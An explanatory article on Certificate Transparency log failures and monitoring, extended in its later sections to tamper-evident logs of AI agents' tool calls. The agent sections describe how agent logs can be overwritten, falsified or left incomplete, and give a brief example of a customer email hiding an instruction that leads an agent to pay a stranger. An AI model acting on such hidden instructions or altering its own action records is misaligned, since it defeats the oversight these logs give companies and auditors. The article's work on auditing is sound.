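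### Free alerts and false alarms

Owners would be more likely to monitor their certificates if monitoring were free. Cloudflare alerts its customers to new certificates, and crt.sh offers a feed that owners can follow. SSLMate's Cert Spotter sends alerts for a fee, which Landau thought many volunteer-run services could not afford. SSLMate also publishes a version of Cert Spotter that anyone can run for free.

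Running a monitor has not always been easy, because log operators protect their servers by limiting how fast each reader can download entries. In June 2025, Andrew Ayer of SSLMate replied to Fiebig's *Digicert and Sectigo logs unavailable for me with certspotter logtailing* (2025) that several people couldn't keep up with Sectigo's logs even with the latest version of certspotter. He thought the limits were too strict. The next month, in *Poor Availability of Sectigo Logs* (2025), a participant asked Sectigo to raise its limit of 400 requests a second instead of lowering it further. Sectigo's Rob Stradling agreed that a higher limit would help monitors clear their backlogs.

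One remedy is to give established monitors priority. In *Problems monitoring Yeti2025* (2025), Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare objected that admitting only those monitors would damage trust in the whole system, and he thought the newer log design was the better first step. Joe DeBlasio of Chrome's CT team, speaking informally, said that restrictive limits conflicted with the goals of transparency.

Free alerts are useful only if owners read them. If the bakery renews its certificate every two months, it gets six harmless alerts a year. The owner may soon stop opening them and could delete a real warning. Cloudflare had the same problem on a far larger scale. Landau therefore urged developers to build tools that send alerts only about certificates the owner didn't request.

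This should be fairly simple for a small site. The bakery's server creates the key for each certificate it orders, so a monitor could compare the keys in the logs with a list from the server and ignore any that match. The certificates used against jabber.ru had keys the service never created, so this check would have flagged them. The check is harder for a large company whose departments order certificates separately, because somebody has to keep the list complete. If a hosting company obtains the certificates, it would have to supply the list.

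### Checking the monitors

A domain owner can't tell from one service's results whether a certificate is missing. Sun and colleagues proposed programs called watchers, which send the same search to several services and compare the results. Anyone could run a small watcher for their own domains, while a larger one would also look for the faults causing the differences.

Their prototype took an average of 163 seconds to check a domain and downloaded about 1.2 megabytes. Checking a few domains was free, but Censys charged at least $0.04 a search for users who needed more than 250 a month, and SSLMate charged about $0.002 a search for those who needed more than ten an hour. The largest domains were much harder to check. Sun and colleagues dropped amazonaws.com, azure.com, netflix.com and zendesk.com from the trial because a search was difficult to finish within 24 hours.

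A watcher can't find a certificate that every service has missed, and may discard one that only a few have found. The prototype treated a certificate as irrelevant if only one or two of the six services returned it, with exceptions for very new and very short-lived certificates. In the trial, this rule harmlessly removed email certificates and some certificates with misread dates. But an attacker who could hide a forged certificate from four services might get the watcher to ignore it even though the other two had found it.

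The design also only partly protects against a dishonest service. A service could hide a certificate from the domain's owner once and then return to normal, and a watcher would catch this only if it ran at the right time. Sun and colleagues suggested running a watcher with every search, but this would help only owners who already monitor their domains.

### Automatic detection for everyone

A central service could instead check every new certificate for all site owners, without waiting for them to sign up. Google's engineers made logging compulsory because they did not expect owners to opt in, and the same reasoning applies to monitoring.

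A program can easily spot some bad certificates. Fina's certificates named a fictional organisation called "TEST D.D.", and most of the domain names in them had never been registered. A program that continuously ran searches like the one that exposed CrossCert could have flagged Fina's first certificate in February 2024.

The jabber.ru certificates would have been much harder to spot. A reputable CA had issued them after its usual check, and they named real domains. They differed from the genuine ones only in small ways. Some lacked the wildcard that the service normally included, and others covered two domains that it normally kept separate. Many honest owners make such changes when they reorganise their servers.

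If a detector treated every such change as suspicious, it would produce a huge number of false alarms. Even a detector that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the 15 million new entries a day would raise 1,500 false alarms daily, although some would concern the same certificate in different logs. Whoever ran the detector would then have to find each domain's owner and get an answer, and many small sites have nobody who could give one. Large companies have security staff, but Cloudflare's mishandled two correct reports of bad certificates.

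## Keeping the logs running: how operators failed

A log is useful only while its operator keeps it online, complete and unaltered, and operators have often failed to do so. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Andrew Ayer counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. Few website visitors could have noticed, because browser makers wrote their rules expecting some logs to fail permanently.

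### Twenty-three failures

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal to the log |
|---|---|---|
| The log issued a receipt but never published the certificate | 6 | 6 |
| The log published certificates after its deadline | 5 | 0 |
| The log was down for days | 5 | 3 |
| The log signed tree heads that contradicted each other | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| An entry did not match the tree | 1 | 1 |
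| The log's signing key was compromised | 1 | 1 |

A split view also produces contradictory tree heads, so these four failures looked like attacks to outsiders. Ayer didn't blame any of them on cheating. In 2016, for example, an operator reused a log's key for a test log, in 2017 another botched a database recovery, and in 2020 somebody connected a test log to the system behind a live one.

The most common cause was signing receipts before publishing the certificates, which led to six failures and, Ayer suspected, four more that he couldn't explain. Six others came from storing the log in an ordinary database, which can become corrupted and is slow to restore. Fragile configuration caused two and cosmic rays another two. The last three came from a manual error, an operator with too few resources, and a break-in.

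Ayer recommended three changes:

- Store the new signed tree head before returning a receipt. An overloaded log then makes certificate authorities (CAs) wait instead of making promises it can't keep.
- Keep the entries in plain numbered files. A log never edits or deletes anything, so it doesn't need most of what a database does.
- Use software that detects configuration mistakes, such as a reused key or two programs writing to the same log.

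He estimated that these changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. Eighteen is the total number of failures known or suspected to have been caused by late publishing, database problems or configuration problems, so the upper estimate assumes that the changes always work.

### One flipped bit in Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021, SSLMate's monitor calculated the root hash of the first 65,569,149 entries in Yeti 2022, one of DigiCert's logs, and got a different value from the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer (2021), in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, traced the fault to entry 65,562,066.

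Ayer posted the two versions of that entry's hash to a mailing list. The correct hash began with the bits 10110111 and the one in the tree began with 10110110. The other 248 bits were identical. He thought a hardware error had flipped the bit, perhaps because of a cosmic ray. DigiCert confirmed that the change had happened before it signed the tree head.

DigiCert could have tried to make the entry and the tree agree in two ways, but neither would have worked:

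- **Change the entry.** DigiCert would have needed different data whose SHA-256 hash was exactly the wrong value. The only known approach is essentially guessing, which would take about 2^256 attempts, a number with 78 digits.
- **Correct the hash.** This would have changed every hash above it, including the top one. DigiCert had already signed the old top hash for a tree of 65,569,149 entries, and signing a second one for the same number of entries would have looked like a split view.

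The fault in Yeti 2022 could not be repaired because the tree itself contained a wrong hash. The receipt for the damaged entry could not be audited either, since anyone checking it would look for the correct hash and not find it. DigiCert permanently stopped accepting new entries to the log. An earlier fault in another log, Nimbus 2018, was repairable because the tree was correct and the server was returning the wrong data.

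If an operator could repair one wrong bit in a log of 65 million certificates without anyone noticing, it could replace a certificate the same way. That is the reason for a penalty that looks harsh for such a small error.

### How Nessie 2025 lost certificates

Nessie 2025, another DigiCert log, failed because its database was too small. DigiCert's account, *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), describes four weeks of missed warnings.

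DigiCert had sized the database for the previous year's traffic. CAs were now issuing more certificates with shorter lifetimes, and new entries were arriving at 2 to 2.5 times the old rate. Around 19 March, somebody also began submitting large numbers of finished certificates, which tripled such requests to Nessie. DigiCert had paid for disks that could handle 10,000 operations a second, but the log needed at least 20,000.

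On 17 March, Google emailed DigiCert about missed publication deadlines. The message took 19 hours to reach the engineers responsible, who reported no major problem. Alerts about slow logs arrived between 20 and 30 March, but nobody acted on them until the 31st. Another alert was set to go off when processors spent 70% of their time waiting for the disks, although anything above 10% already meant poor performance. DigiCert blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

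By then, the log had issued receipts for certificates that it never published. *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) reports that Chrome found several such cases by auditing a sample of receipts. The audit is a weak defence against a targeted attack, but it works well for detecting certificates lost by an overloaded database, because those losses don't depend on who might be checking.

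DigiCert's Wyvern and Sphinx logs for certificates expiring in the first half of 2025 also broke down that month, although they ran different software. That left DigiCert with only Yeti 2025 for those certificates. Yeti used the same software as Nessie and had reached 1.25 billion entries. DigiCert had tested that software only up to a billion and warned that Yeti might fail too. The Chrome team hoped to keep it until 1 July, because admitting a replacement takes about 100 days. On 9 July, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that the log had suffered unrecoverable errors.

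Chrome's Devon O'Brien advised operators to stop accepting certificates as soon as a log malfunctions, since a short pause does much less harm than a broken promise. Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert, which had been running logs for about a decade, replied that the advice "is new to me but makes total sense".

### The possible theft of a signing key

In May 2020, an intruder broke into DigiCert's CT2 log through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. Rowley (2020) explained in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that the Salt server was open to the internet because the hosting company had offered no private network when DigiCert set up the log.

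Anyone who has a log's key can sign receipts for certificates that the log has never seen. Rowley first wrote that the key had been compromised, then that DigiCert had no proof either way. The intruder had not tried to hide and was running other services on the machines, apparently without realising that the key was there. DigiCert decided to treat the key as compromised. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) reports that the company had planned to stop the log's signing on 1 May, the day before the break-in, but had postponed the date after industry feedback.

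Chrome stopped relying on the log, as it would have after a flipped bit. O'Brien (2020) explained in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome can't distinguish accidental from intentional misbehaviour and treats nearly every incident as intentional. Chrome continued to count the log's old receipts, because ignoring them would have made millions of certificates fail.

### How browsers retire a log

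Google Chrome assigns each log a state, which determines whether the log's receipts still count. The last two columns below apply to receipts embedded in certificates.

| State | Meaning | Counts as a live log? | Counts towards the number of receipts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending | Chrome is testing the log | No | No |
| Qualified | Chrome has accepted it, but some copies don't have it on their lists yet | Yes | Yes |
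| Usable | Every copy that enforces the rules has it | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only | It accepts no new certificates but stays online | Yes | Yes |
| Retired | It failed or closed | No | Yes, if issued before retirement |
| Rejected | Its certificates have all expired, or it failed Chrome's tests | No | No |

Apple uses the same states but waits at least 74 days before it declares a qualified log usable.

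Suppose the bakery obtained a 90-day certificate on 1 March 2025, with one receipt from Nessie 2025 and another from a log run by a different operator. Chrome retired Nessie on 15 April. When a customer opened the bakery's site at the end of that month, Chrome checked three things:

1. Does the certificate have two receipts that count? Yes. Nessie signed its receipt before it was retired.
2. Do they come from different operators? Yes.
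3. Is at least one of the logs still live? Yes, the second one.

The page loaded normally. If Nessie had lost the bakery's entry, a monitor could still have found it in the second log. But if the second log had also been retired in May, the certificate would have failed the third check, and visitors would have seen a warning until the bakery replaced it.

The second check matters because one operator's logs can fail together. Nessie, Wyvern and Sphinx all failed in March 2025, and a certificate with receipts only from those three would have stopped working.

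When a log is retired, sites that send their receipts separately have to replace that log's receipts themselves. Other sites usually don't need to do anything. Ayer argued in 2021 that log failures were the least likely reason for replacing a certificate early. Mistakes by CAs had caused far more replacements, and sometimes a CA had to replace every active certificate it had issued.

Retiring a log doesn't fully undo the theft of its key. A thief could backdate a receipt to before the log's retirement, and Chrome would still count it towards the required two. The third check then becomes the only real protection, so an attacker who also controls a CA needs the help of one live log instead of two. This weakness lasts until the retired log's certificates have expired and Chrome rejects the log completely.

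This protection also depends on CAs putting the same entry in logs run by several organisations, which is easy when the entry is a small public file. If a law let each company keep its AI agents' records in a single log, there would be no second copy after a fault like Yeti's or Nessie's.

### Eight operators and a disputed bill

According to Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, only eight organisations ran logs for Chrome in October 2025: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Geomys, Google, IPng Networks, Let's Encrypt, Sectigo and TrustAsia. Chrome expects each log to be available 99% of the time and its contents to be correct 100% of the time. Google's security engineers take turns handling incidents and aim to respond within 24 hours, so Google judges its own logs as well as its competitors'. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets Google remove a log "at any time, and for any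 reason".

Cost is one reason there are so few operators. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) wrote that Let's Encrypt's annual cloud costs for its logs were approaching seven figures. Each log covered six months of expiry dates and filled 7 to 10 terabytes, and one test log had failed when its database reached a 16-terabyte limit. Readers trying to download entire logs often overloaded the databases.

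Let's Encrypt stopped accepting certificates in these logs at the end of November 2025. McPherrin (2026), in *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*, confirmed that the last of them would shut down after the end of February 2026. Let's Encrypt's newer logs, Sycamore and Willow, replaced them.

MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes the bill. At Amazon's published price, storing 20 terabytes in a database costs $27,600 a year. MerkleMap puts the whole database system at no more than $100,000 to $200,000 on Amazon's cloud, or under $20,000 on dedicated hardware. It suspects that data transfer, which Aas didn't mention, would account for any larger sum. It also points out that Amazon is a major sponsor of Let's Encrypt and sells the file storage that the new logs can use.

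MerkleMap has an interest too, since it runs a monitoring service and would have to adapt it to the new logs. Its storage calculation also doesn't fully answer Aas, who blamed the use of a database, including the powerful machines needed to serve readers, and not just the price of disk space. Neither side published an itemised bill, but MerkleMap's own database of more than 18 billion certificates suggests that much of the expense comes from renting from a large cloud company. An organisation planning a log for AI agents shouldn't assume that it will cost a million dollars a year.

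### Logs that publish before they promise

The newer design, which Filippo Valsorda suggested in 2023, is called a static log and follows the first two of Ayer's recommendations. It publishes an entry before returning the receipt, so if overloaded, it would make CAs wait or turn them away. Nessie instead accepted their certificates and lost some of them.

A static log stores its tree in files called tiles, each holding up to 256 hashes or certificates. A full tile never changes, so ordinary web servers can copy it and deliver it cheaply. The reader downloads the tiles and calculates the inclusion proof, whereas in an old-style log the server calculates the proof and sends less than a kilobyte. A tile of hashes is 8 kilobytes and covers eight levels of the tree, so a proof in a 28-level tree requires about four tiles, or 32 kilobytes.

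Static logs can't look up a proof from a certificate's hash, as MerkleMap objects, but the receipt gives the entry's position, so anyone with the receipt can find the right tiles. MerkleMap also says its own old-style software publishes without delay. If so, Ayer's first recommendation doesn't require a new kind of log.

MerkleMap's security complaint concerns Sunlight, a program for running static logs. Sunlight generates a log's signing key from a 32-byte file and accepts any contents, even all zeros. MerkleMap argues that if a disk fault wiped the file, the log could keep running with a key anyone could guess. MerkleMap says that Sunlight's author replied that this was not a vulnerability, and that Google banned MerkleMap's employees from the mailing list where the discussion took place.

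Chrome has accepted static logs since April 2025 and requires them to publish each entry within one minute. When only one operator had applied, Chrome's *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (DeBlasio, 2025) described the robustness of the new software as "unproven" and asked operators to keep offering old-style logs for early 2027. Cloudflare launched both kinds in July 2025, as Valenta (2025) announced in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*. SSLMate's inventory, which includes test logs, lists 57 logs running one of the three main static programs and 84 running Google's older Trillian software.

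### Failures in 2026

Operators continued to make mistakes in 2026, though the three incidents below did not involve lost certificates.

In January, Geomys, the company where Valsorda works, took its static log Tuscolo2025h2 offline after the period it covered had ended. Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, reported that the shutdown went "uneventfully". Ayer quickly pointed out that Chrome still listed the log as usable. Chrome doesn't check that a certificate expires within the log's period, so it would have accepted the log's receipts for certificates expiring outside that period, even though nobody could look them up in the log.

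In March 2026, Sectigo's old-style log Elephant2026h1 fell below 99% availability. *Elephant2026h1 outage yesterday (2026-03-24)* (Stradling, 2026) explains that Sectigo's servers in Manchester had been running at full capacity when one crashed. Staff moved that server's work to the others, and a second crashed under the extra load. Sectigo promised more machines by mid-May.

In May, Ayer found two neighbouring entries in a log that was still applying to join Chrome's list. Judging by their timestamps, the log had missed its publishing deadline. The operator replied that the log had broken no promise because it had never returned receipts for the entries. In *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, Ayer (2026) answered that "we don't trust the word of log operators" and that the signed tree head covering the entries should be proof enough.

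Philippe Boneff, another participant, wasn't convinced that this reasoning applied to timestamps in a log that publishes first. Ayer didn't want Chrome to reject the log over a short delay that its operator had already addressed, but he worried about the precedent. Chrome sometimes punishes a CA by rejecting certificates logged after a certain date, and a dishonest log could help the CA evade the ban by backdating its entries. Outsiders can spot the backdating in the public entries, but they would probably never obtain the backdated receipts.

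### Making the log part of the certificate

Merkle Tree Certificates carry their own inclusion proofs, so they would not need separate receipts. Each CA would run its own public log. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) says the design makes it impossible to issue a certificate without putting it in a public tree.

Someone other than the CA still has to check that the CA shows every reader the same log. Under the testing rules in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026), a second organisation, called a mirroring cosigner, copies the log and signs it too. Chrome requires both signatures on a standalone certificate. Chrome can also download certain tree heads, called landmarks, in advance, and a site covered by one needs to send only a proof. Google's servers check that a mirror has copied the log before Chrome trusts a landmark.

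In an early trial, Cloudflare issued such certificates for 1,000 domains, and half the users of recent Chrome test versions could accept them. Valenta reported in *MTC experiment early results* that the proofs were at most 512 bytes, or 16 hashes, and expected 700 to 800 bytes if the whole web took part. Each site kept an ordinary certificate as a backup.

Google's three-stage plan, published in February 2026, starts with the trial with Cloudflare. In the first quarter of 2027, Google intends to invite organisations that had a usable log in Chrome before 1 February 2026 to start issuing the certificates publicly. Other CAs could join from the third quarter. Running a log therefore now brings a commercial advantage, which might attract more operators than public spirit has.

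By December 2026 the plan had support well beyond Google:

- Benjamin and colleagues, who now include engineers from Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Geomys, published another draft of the standard in July.
- TrustAsia and Geomys applied to join Chrome's test programme that summer, as *Quantum Security & PQC* reported.
- Apple committed its root store to the new certificates in September. Ivezic (2026), in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*, reported rules calling for three cosignatures and seven-day validity.
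- Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announced a new CA. It was due to start issuing in early 2027 and had applied to four root stores, according to Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*. On 3 December, Ferreira (2026), in *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, reported that the company was speeding up its move.
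- Let's Encrypt (2026) received more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public funder, to develop a CA of this kind by the end of 2027.

The design doesn't make logs less likely to break. A CA would need its own log to issue certificates, so a fault like Yeti's could interrupt its business, whereas today it would send its certificates to another log. Certificates of the older kind will also remain valid, so an attacker could present a forged one. Google doesn't plan to let sites tell Chrome to refuse the older kind until the third stage.

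## Deciding what an AI agent's log must record

A certificate has no effect until a website presents it to a browser, so the certificate can carry a receipt from the log for the browser to check. An AI agent's action takes effect as soon as the agent performs it. Nobody has to present the action afterwards, so there may be no point at which someone can ask for proof that it was logged.

### A payment, an email and a deleted file

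Suppose the retailer's agent refunds a customer, emails a supplier and deletes a file from the retailer's own server.

The refund is the most like a certificate, because the agent has to instruct a bank to move the money, and the bank could refuse any instruction that came without a receipt.

The email passes through the retailer's mail server and then the supplier's. Either server could check for a receipt, but mail servers don't do this today, and a check made after the supplier has read the message is too late to stop it.

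The deletion involves nobody outside the company. The retailer owns the agent, the server and any log the server keeps. The deletion also destroys what an investigator would want to examine, unless a backup survives.

| Action | Outside party that must take part | Record outside the retailer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The bank | The bank's transaction record |
| Email | The supplier's mail server | The supplier's copy |
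| Deleted file | None | None |

### What counts as one entry

The tool call is the obvious unit to log. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes recording every action that a policy might cover, including tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and handoffs to other agents.

A log can also use a larger unit, the whole session. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packs an agent's run into one signed bundle of model calls, tool calls, approvals and software versions. An investigator can then see, for example, which email the agent read before it paid a refund. But if the software seals the bundle only when the session ends, somebody could alter it before then, or a crash could destroy it.

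A log can also record permissions, but a permission doesn't prove that the permitted action happened. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a service that decides whether each tool call may run and logs the decision. When Shaw deliberately broke parts of the system, Oathpost recorded 287 decisions that never reached the program that requested them. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, when that program would normally have stopped waiting.

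Tool calls are probably the best basic unit, as long as each entry also identifies its session and the permission behind it.

### Which fields an entry needs

A log that records an action without its details can be nearly useless. *Auditable Agents* gives the example of an entry showing that an agent queried a database, but not the query or the result. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found a similar gap in a draft standard for agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). The draft's minimum fields include the action requested but not details such as an email's recipient.

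The fullest list is in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), whose prototype records eight things about each action. The last column shows what each might contain for a hypothetical refund.

| Field | What it holds | In the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and inputs the model proposed | Refund €45 for order 1182 to a named account |
| Policy check | The rules applied, their verdicts and the policy version | Refunds under €50 allowed, version 12 |
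| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and what they saw | None needed |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | Payment instruction sent to the bank |
| Effects | What changed or came back | Accepted, with a bank reference |
| Context | What the agent had read, with hashes | The customer's email |
| Code | Hashes of the agent program and its tools | Agent 2.4, refund tool 1.9 |
| Delegation | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | The customer-service agent |

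Separate fields make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in an artificial log and searched for the rule check connected with it. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. They wrote both the failure and the queries, so a real investigation might be harder.

Some legal questions need still more detail. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a basic log that shows what happened, when, and whether it was permitted. Investigators can't determine from such a log whether protected data left the company unless it also records the type of data and whether the destination was outside the company. Nor can they determine whether a human could have stepped in unless it records who had the authority and how much time they had. Anyone drafting a mandate should therefore start with the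 questions investigators will ask, then choose the fields needed to answer them.

The log entry for an approval must identify what was approved. In an example that Zhao constructed, a user clicks "confirm" in a chat window and the agent logs the click, but the company's permission server has no approval for the email's recipient and attachment. The click shows only that somebody using the account confirmed something. To show that a person approved this email, the entry has to link the approval to the exact recipient and attachment.

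### Who writes the entry

The agent is the worst choice to keep its own log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons or tools can overwrite.

The software that runs the agent could write the log instead, but an intruder or a dishonest company may control that software too. *Hearsay*, a preprint that Zhao cites, introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that such software kept about itself. Each entry in the log included the hash of the one before, forming a hash chain. Checking the chain exposed none of the 28 changes, while a log kept outside the software exposed all of them.

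Keeping the log in a separate program helps only if that program can observe what the agent does. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a prototype for personal computers that keeps its log in a program the agent can't edit. But the agent runs commands itself and then reports the results, so PunkGo records the agent's own account.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a go-between program that closes that gap for some actions. The program holds the passwords and keys, performs the action and writes the entry. The refund agent would never have the bank password, so it couldn't pay anyone without going through CapSeal. This doesn't cover actions that need no password or key. Jin and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't fully control the machine, but the retailer's own administrators usually do.

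If the retailer may be dishonest, the service that the agent calls is the best party to write the log entry. Seyedkazemi Ardebili mentions a design called *Notarized Agents*, in which services sign receipts for the calls they receive, encrypt the receipts for the agent's owner and publish them in a log. A bank could do this for refunds, but no outside service could do it for the deleted file.

### Holding the action until its record is safe

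A company can make its agents wait for the log, which comes close to the browser's refusal of unlogged certificates. Oathpost does this in four steps:

1. The software running the agent sends Oathpost the proposed tool call.
2. Oathpost checks the call against the company's rules.
3. It writes the decision to the log and waits until the database confirms that the entry is on disk.
4. Only then does it send the decision back.

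If Oathpost can't save the entry, it returns an error instead of a decision. The company chooses in advance whether the software then refuses the call or goes ahead and saves a note that the call ran without a decision. Oathpost's default is to go ahead, so a mandate meant to stop unlogged actions would have to require the setting that refuses the call.

The wait in the third step matters because databases can report an entry as saved while it is still only in memory. Shaw ran five tests that allowed this and then crashed the database. Each test lost at least one decision from the log after Oathpost had already sent it, for a total of seven. The hash chain passed its checks each time because the lost entries were the newest, so losing them only made the chain shorter. With the wait in place, Shaw ran 70 tests covering 13 kinds of fault and 155,946 requests, and the log contained every decision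 that Oathpost sent.

A traditional Certificate Transparency (CT) receipt is only a promise to publish the certificate within a day. This delay is acceptable because browsers can stop trusting a certificate if a problem is found later. But if an AI agent issues a mistaken refund, the retailer may never recover the money, so a promise to log the refund within a day is much less useful.

Waiting for the disk adds a delay. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measured it in a prototype called RuntimeGuard-AI V2, whose signed receipts state whether the record is safely on disk. A receipt took about 0.14 milliseconds when the system didn't wait for the disk and 16 milliseconds when it did. In normal operation, Oathpost took a median of 32 milliseconds for the whole decision, including the policy checks. A language model often takes a second or more to choose its next action,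 so few users would notice the delay.

The limit on volume could be a bigger problem. Oathpost adds each customer's entries one at a time. In Shaw's tests, which all ran on one laptop, one customer could typically get 58.5 decisions a second with 99% of them arriving within half a second. That is about five million a day, but a thousand agents each making a tool call every ten seconds would need 100 a second. Four customers with separate logs got about three times as many decisions in total, so a large company could split its log. A proper server might also do much better than the laptop.

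If agents must wait for the log, they also stop when it fails. When Shaw crashed the database, Oathpost refused nearly every request until the database was running again. A certificate authority (CA) can send its certificates to another log, but a company with a single private log has nowhere else to send its records. NovaFabric instead never makes the agent wait, but it may drop events when its storage is full or its collector is unreachable.

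A rule could require the wait only where mistakes could do serious harm. According to Shaw, an IETF draft called Agent Audit Trail specifies an advance record of high-risk actions and of actions the system denies. Under such a rule, the retailer's agent could look up an order during an outage but couldn't issue a refund.

### One refund, from tool call to proof

Agent Flight Recorder puts all eight fields in one entry, but nobody can fill in the effects before the action. A system that makes the agent wait therefore needs two entries, one for the request and one for the result. A design that combined Oathpost's order of events with a Merkle tree could handle the €45 refund like this:

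1. The agent asks to refund €45 for order 1182.
2. The policy service checks the rules and writes the request entry, which contains everything in the table except the execution and effects. It becomes entry 6,204 in the log.
3. The service adds the entry to the tree, saves everything to disk and signs a new tree head.
4. It sends back its permission with a receipt that includes the entry's position and an inclusion proof.
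5. The refund tool sends the instruction to the bank, which accepts it.
6. The service writes the result as entry 6,209, with the bank's reference and the same identifier as the request.

By the time the customer disputes the refund months later, the log has grown to 10,000 entries. The retailer hands over the two entries, the latest signed tree head and 14 hashes for each entry, so the customer can check that both entries are in the log. Each set of hashes is a 448-byte proof, the size Zhang measured in PunkGo for a log of that length.

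The customer still has to know that the retailer isn't showing somebody else a different log. Agent Flight Recorder addresses this by publishing a hash of its log on a public blockchain at regular intervals. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that publishing one hash for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 for 100,000 entries on a cheap network. In their tests, each forked log looked valid on its own, but comparing the logs with the published hashes exposed every fork.

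If the system crashes after the fourth step, the log may contain a request with no result. The retailer then has to ask the bank whether the refund went through.

### The standards drafts and the prototypes

The IETF's closest general design is the architecture for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), RFC 9943. In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement, and a log records it and returns a receipt. RFC 9943 doesn't define what an agent's log entry should contain. Two drafts published in 2026 build on SCITT.

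*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log for agents that use the Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP). The log must accept five kinds of entry, which record that a platform has created, suspended, reinstated, deprecated or revoked an agent. The retailer could use the log to prove that the refund agent existed on a certain day, but not that the agent paid anyone. The platform that issues the agent's identity also signs the entries and runs the log. This stops the agent from forging its own history, but a dishonest platform could still show different readers different logs. Hood leaves the detailed rules for outside witnesses and monitors to a later version.

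Hood's AGTP draft also contains a circular requirement. The entry for a new agent must include the agent's identifier, which is a hash of its identity document, but that document must include the receipt for the entry. CT solved a similar problem with precertificates, but the draft as written has no equivalent step.

*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) covers an agent's actions as well as its messages. It defines a signed record of a session, with separate entries for messages, tool calls, results, reasoning and system events. Agents from different companies can use the same format, and a SCITT log could hold the records. Unlike Oathpost, the format doesn't make an agent wait for its log.

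| Proposal | Status | What it records | Reported measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCITT | IETF architecture | Any signed statement | Not applicable |
| AGTP log | Individual draft specification | Changes to an agent's identity | None |
| Verifiable agent conversations | Draft specification | A session | None |
| PunkGo | Open-source prototype | Each action | 0.7–1.3 ms per action |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Prototype | Each action | 0.05 ms and 512 bytes per entry |
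| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | Research prototype | Each policy decision | 0.14 ms, or 16 ms once on disk |
| NovaFabric | Experimental software | A whole session | 65% of the expected types of evidence captured |
| Oathpost | Development version | Each policy decision | 32 ms per decision |

The delays come from different machines and cover different work, so they don't show which system is fastest.

There is little evidence that anyone relies on these agent logs in ordinary business. Hood refers to "conformant deployments" of AGTP but names none. Shaw calls Oathpost's design deployed but tested a development version, 0.1.0-dev. Bindschaedler and colleagues used mostly artificial workloads, plus 38 events from real coding sessions. NovaFabric can export evidence for outsiders to check, but no independent party had yet tried to do so. Beshane rebuilt RuntimeGuard-AI after the released version failed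 to reproduce the performance claimed in an earlier paper. A government that required such logs now would rely on designs tested mainly by their own developers.

### Whether an entry is true

All these systems can preserve a false entry intact. PunkGo checks that a reported result has the right format, but not that the result exists. In NovaFabric, anyone with the signing key can sign a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check would detect it.

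The best partial answer is to compare the entry with a record kept by somebody else. In Zhao's invented example, a company claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent in March. An auditor has the logs of the agent, the permission server and the mail server. All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment of one email, but the permission server's log has no approval for another. If that log is complete, the second email disproves the company's claim.

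The mail server also shows four such emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has only three and still passes its checks. The auditor can't be sure the agent sent the fourth email, because people use the same account. Matching the two records works well only if each agent has its own account and both sides record the same identifier for each action.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

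Birkholz and colleagues include the model's reasoning in the log when it is available, but warn that it may differ from the reasoning that produced the action. An entry that includes the reasoning proves only that the model produced those words. Agent Flight Recorder leaves the reasoning out, partly because it can expose private information and some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

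What the agent had read is often better evidence than the agent's own explanation. If the customer's email contained a hidden instruction to pay a stranger, investigators would find it through the context field. They could then give the same email to a test copy of the agent and see whether it makes the same mistake.

Replaying the original session is less informative. NovaFabric can rerun a session using the model's stored responses, and in ten test scenarios it never had to contact a live model. But only two of ten sessions involving tools ran to completion, because NovaFabric didn't also substitute the tools' stored responses. Even a perfect replay would only reproduce the model's answers, without showing why it gave them.

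### Whether anything is missing

A company can't prove from its log alone that the log is complete. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent sends only approved emails, and in the other, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so nobody can tell from it which history is true. Signatures and hash chains don't help, because they protect only the entries that somebody wrote.

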